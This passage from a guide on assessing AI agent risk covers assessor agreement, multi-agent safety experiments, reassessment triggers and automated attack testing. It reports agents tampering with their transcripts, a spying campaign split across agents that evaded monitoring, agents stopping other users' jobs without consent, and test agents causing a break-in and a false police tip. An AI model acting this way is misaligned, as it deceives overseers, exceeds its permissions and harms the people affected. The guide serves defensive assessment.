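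They also define a near-miss as an event that stops short of a control incident but presents a foreseeable or imminent risk of one. If the booking agent tries the old login and finds that it no longer works, no harm results, but the developer learns something about how likely an incident is. A business that records only harmful events would lose that evidence.

The guidance sets out ten voluntary practices for preparing for, detecting, responding to, recovering from and reporting incidents. They include limiting communication between agents to intended channels, scoring the severity of incidents and near-misses, and strengthening containment before agents resume work. The practices are mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision. The booking developer needs only a few of them, such as limiting the agent's access and recording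 near-misses.

### When assessors disagree

There is little direct evidence on how often two assessors of the same AI agent agree. The nearest evidence comes from other fields. Ball and Watt, for example, found that people rated the same leisure hazards very differently.

Two assessors could read the same logs equally carefully and report very different figures if they define a behavior differently. In the Hugging Face investigation, METR reports that at least 20% of the agents in its data showed clear interest in tampering with their transcripts. Earlier estimates, which used looser criteria and counted some other kinds of tampering, were around 50%.

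An organisation can measure agreement among its own assessors by having two people tier the same agents without consulting each other. The percentage of matching tiers can mislead, however, when most agents fall in one tier. Cohen's kappa, a standard statistic, corrects for the matches that chance would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and a kappa of 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Suppose two assessors sort the travel company's 40 agents, and each puts 36 in Tier 3 and four in Tier 2. They agree on 34 agents, or 85%. By chance they would agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82%, so kappa is 0.03 ÷ 0.18, or about 0.17. The assessors hardly agree on which agents belong in the lower tier. A high percentage of agreement can hide this problem, especially with ARC, because it puts most agents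 in its top tier.

The assessors should then find the first answer on which they differ. If one thinks the agent can send email and the other doesn't, they can check its settings. If they interpret "confidential" differently, the organisation should rewrite the definition and score the affected agents again. If they disagree about likelihood, they may need to run a test. Averaging the two scores would hide the reason for the difference, which is sometimes a route that only one assessor noticed.

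### Teams of agents that share a goal

An assessor can study every agent correctly and still misjudge the team. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes a spying campaign in which attackers divided harmful work among agents, and Anthropic's monitoring failed to catch it. Teams can also behave less safely when nobody attacks them.

Shen, Zhu and colleagues found that teams of agents could make less ethical choices than one agent using the same model. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) investigated why in *Aligning AI Teams*. They gave two software tasks to a single coding agent and to a team of nine, in which a project manager divided the work among eight coders. They tested five Anthropic models and usually ran each arrangement about 30 times per model.

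In the first task, the agents built a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They were supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. The researchers had made it impossible to do both, so the agents had to choose between safety and cost. The second task involved a news recommender, and most of the popular articles were misinformation.

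The table shows how much lower the team's average safety score was. For the first task, the score is the share of sepsis cases caught, and for the second, it is the share of recommended articles that weren't misinformation.

| Model | Sepsis program | News recommender |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 59 points lower | 3 points lower |
| Opus 4.7 | 36 points lower | 12 to 17 points lower |
| Opus 4.6 | 35 points lower | 12 to 17 points lower |
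| Opus 4.1 | 5 points lower | 12 to 17 points lower |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 1 point lower | 12 to 17 points lower |

Mythos Preview, the most capable model, had the largest gap on one task and the smallest on the other. A good result from a single agent, or from a team on a different task, therefore doesn't predict how a team will behave.

Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each agent keeps to its own part and none looks after the whole. Teams tested the finished sepsis program, noticed that it missed patients and tried to fix it less often than the single agent did. Averaged across the models, the single agent scored 24 points higher than the team, but the difference fell to 4 points after the researchers accounted for those three behaviours.

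That calculation may overstate how much of the gap the behaviours explain. Claude Sonnet 4.6 identified the behaviours in the transcripts after the researchers had told it how each run ended. It had to support each judgement with a quotation, but knowing the outcome could still have influenced those judgements. In the recommender task, the same behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one model.

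Having agents review each other's work did not reliably help, even when reviewers were told to look for safety problems. A group chat helped some models on the sepsis task. The most reliable remedy combined a written statement of the safety requirements with a safety lead, a coder responsible for the whole system and authorized to change any part of it. On the sepsis task, this combination raised the score by 32 points over the ordinary team, compared with 26 for the lead alone and 15 for the document alone.

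In a test on ten consulting proposals, teams using Opus 4.1 also scored lower on ethics than a single agent, and similar remedies helped. The gap was smaller for other models. All the models came from one company, and the software tasks forced a choice that real projects may avoid, so the figures are poor estimates of how often a working team will cause harm. The results are still good evidence for testing the whole team and for naming the agent or person responsible for the combined result.

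### Agents that serve different people

Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, studied agents that each acted for a different user but shared a resource. They wrote 77 scenarios in four settings and tested up to five models, usually running each arrangement 20 times per scenario. For comparison, they also had a single coordinator handle everyone's requests. The table shows the results for two Claude models when the team's agents could communicate.

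| Setting | What counts as success | Opus 5: coordinator / team | Sonnet 5: coordinator / team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers share a computing budget | Value of finished jobs, as a share of the best possible | 64% / 30% | 32% / 12% |
| Programmers share a release deadline | Value of software fixes included, as a share of the best possible | 92% / 81% | 93% / 78% |
| Patients share a clinic's calendar | Urgent patient seen in time and displaced patient rebooked | 84% / 71% | 74% / 65% |

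In the fourth setting, where personal assistants arranged group orders and trips, the coordinator honoured one user's particular request about twice as often as the team did.

The agents failed in different ways. With a shared budget, the proportion of Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of 16. Agents using GPT and Qwen models often stopped or reduced other users' jobs without consent. In the group orders, somebody nearly always sent the request to the agent that placed the order, but the message reached that agent's working context in time in only 47% to 67% of cases.

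Different failures also needed different remedies. When the researchers reran failed Opus 5 runs, 46% succeeded without any changes and 73% succeeded with a check that blocked each order until the agent had read its messages. Putting one agent in charge of checkout made almost no difference in that task, but a team lead helped considerably with the shared budget. In the clinic, stricter booking instructions raised the Opus 5 team's score from 71% to 95%, above its coordinator's. Separate agents can therefore do better than one, but only with a control that addresses how the team fails.

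More communication isn't always better. In the runs the researchers compared, Opus 5 teams in the clinic did better without messaging (81%) than with it (70%). Both kinds of team could share patient notes.

A coordinator receives every user's request, so an attacker who fools it may be able to reach everyone's information. These scores don't measure that risk. If the travel company replaced separate customer agents with one coordinator, it might get fewer muddled bookings but a larger blast radius. The assessor should score both designs before choosing.

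Agents that never communicate can still act alike because they use the same model. *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (2026) compared how people and agents chose roads after a shared warning. Of 240 people, 129 averaged under an hour per journey, but none of the agents did. The paper recommends testing whole populations because individually reasonable choices can add up to a poor result.

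### What tier to give a team

ARC gives a group of agents the tier of its riskiest member. This is a sensible minimum, because adding safer agents doesn't remove a dangerous agent's access. But it doesn't account for risk that comes from agents working together. In the sepsis experiment, a team of nine agents missed many more patients than a single agent did, even though all nine used the same model.

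The rule also may not account for what agents can do together. Suppose one agent can read only the booking system and another can read only the staff calendar. Each scores 1 for system reach under ARC, but if they share information, the pair reaches several internal systems, which scores 2. The assessor should score the team as if it were one agent with all its members' tools, data and permissions, and use that result if it is higher than any member's tier.

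A combined score still leaves out diffusion of responsibility, which a list of permissions can't reveal. When the riskiest member is already in Tier 3, the team's tier also can't rise. The organisation has to decide separately whether to test the team, and the experiments suggest that it should whenever agents depend on each other's work.

### Changes that should trigger a reassessment

Scheduling annual reviews of an assessment is useful, but an agent can change a great deal between them. The following changes should prompt an earlier review.

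| Change | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| A new model, or a new version of the same one | Tests for attacks and for the agent's own errors |
| A new tool, plugin, permission or credential | Diagram, threat mapping and tier |
| A new source of outside text, such as a web form | Threat mapping and attack tests |
| Fewer approval steps or longer unsupervised work | Tier, likelihood and tests |
| A new purpose, group of users or kind of data | Tier and impact analysis |
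| Another agent, or memory that several agents share | Diagram and tests of the whole team |
| An incident or near-miss | The affected rows, and any others that depend on the same control |
| A newly published attack on similar agents | Attack tests and the likelihood of the affected rows |

The developer only has to redo the parts of the assessment that a change affects. If OpenClaw gains a calendar plugin, the developer can add it to the diagram, consider what it could do combined with each existing tool, and test the new risks. A new version of Claude needs new tests but no new diagram if its access stays the same.

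After an incident, the organisation should first find out why the agent acted as it did. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports METR's proposal that AI companies log such incidents systematically and investigate the most serious ones in depth, ideally with independent researchers. The cause affects which parts of the assessment to repeat. If the booking agent leaked a record because of hidden text in an email, the developer should test the agent's defences against prompt injection. If it leaked the record while working around a failed command, the developer should test how the agent behaves when other tasks fail.

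### Repeating the tests automatically

Software teams commonly use an automated build process, which assembles and tests a program whenever somebody changes it. They can add part of the threat assessment to this process:

1. A script compares the agent's settings with the inventory record and stops the release if they don't match.
2. The system starts a copy of the agent with invented data and no connection to real customers.
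3. It runs a saved set of attacks and routine requests, including some tasks that the agent can't complete.
4. It compares the number of failures with a limit that the owner has set.
5. It saves the results and the exact versions beside the relevant rows of the risk map, and alerts the owner if the agent has exceeded the limit.

The booking developer could run all these checks on a test machine before each update. The first check is easy to run and reliable because settings either match or they don't. The attack tests are harder to interpret because the same agent can give different results on the same day.

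Suppose the agent leaks a record in 1.5% of attacks, and the build process runs 200 attacks on each release and blocks any release with more than three leaks. If the attempts are independent, the process would block about 35% of releases even if the leak rate had not changed. A release whose true rate had doubled to 3% would still pass about 15% of the time. With 2,000 attacks and a limit of 44 leaks, the process would block less than 1% of unchanged releases and pass about 2% of those with the doubled rate, but the tests would cost ten times as much.

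Testing teams is even more expensive. Paliskara and colleagues estimate that running 74 of their scenarios once with Opus 5 teams processes about 3.4 billion tokens, the small pieces of text that models read and write. An organisation might therefore run a short set of tests after every change and save the full set for new models and major changes.

The build process also misses changes that don't involve the code, such as when a model provider updates a model, the agent saves something harmful to memory, or customers start using the agent for a new purpose. The organisation therefore needs to test the running version on a schedule too. It also has to add new attacks to the saved set, because developers may otherwise tune the agent until it withstands the old ones but remains vulnerable to others.

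Automatic tests can cause harm. The break-in at Hugging Face and the false tip to the police each started in a test. NIST, NSA and CISA recommend limiting AI-run attack tests of controls to settings where actions outside the test's scope couldn't harm critical systems. Before each run, the build process should therefore try to reach the internet, the production database and other agents from inside the test environment, and cancel the run if any connection works.
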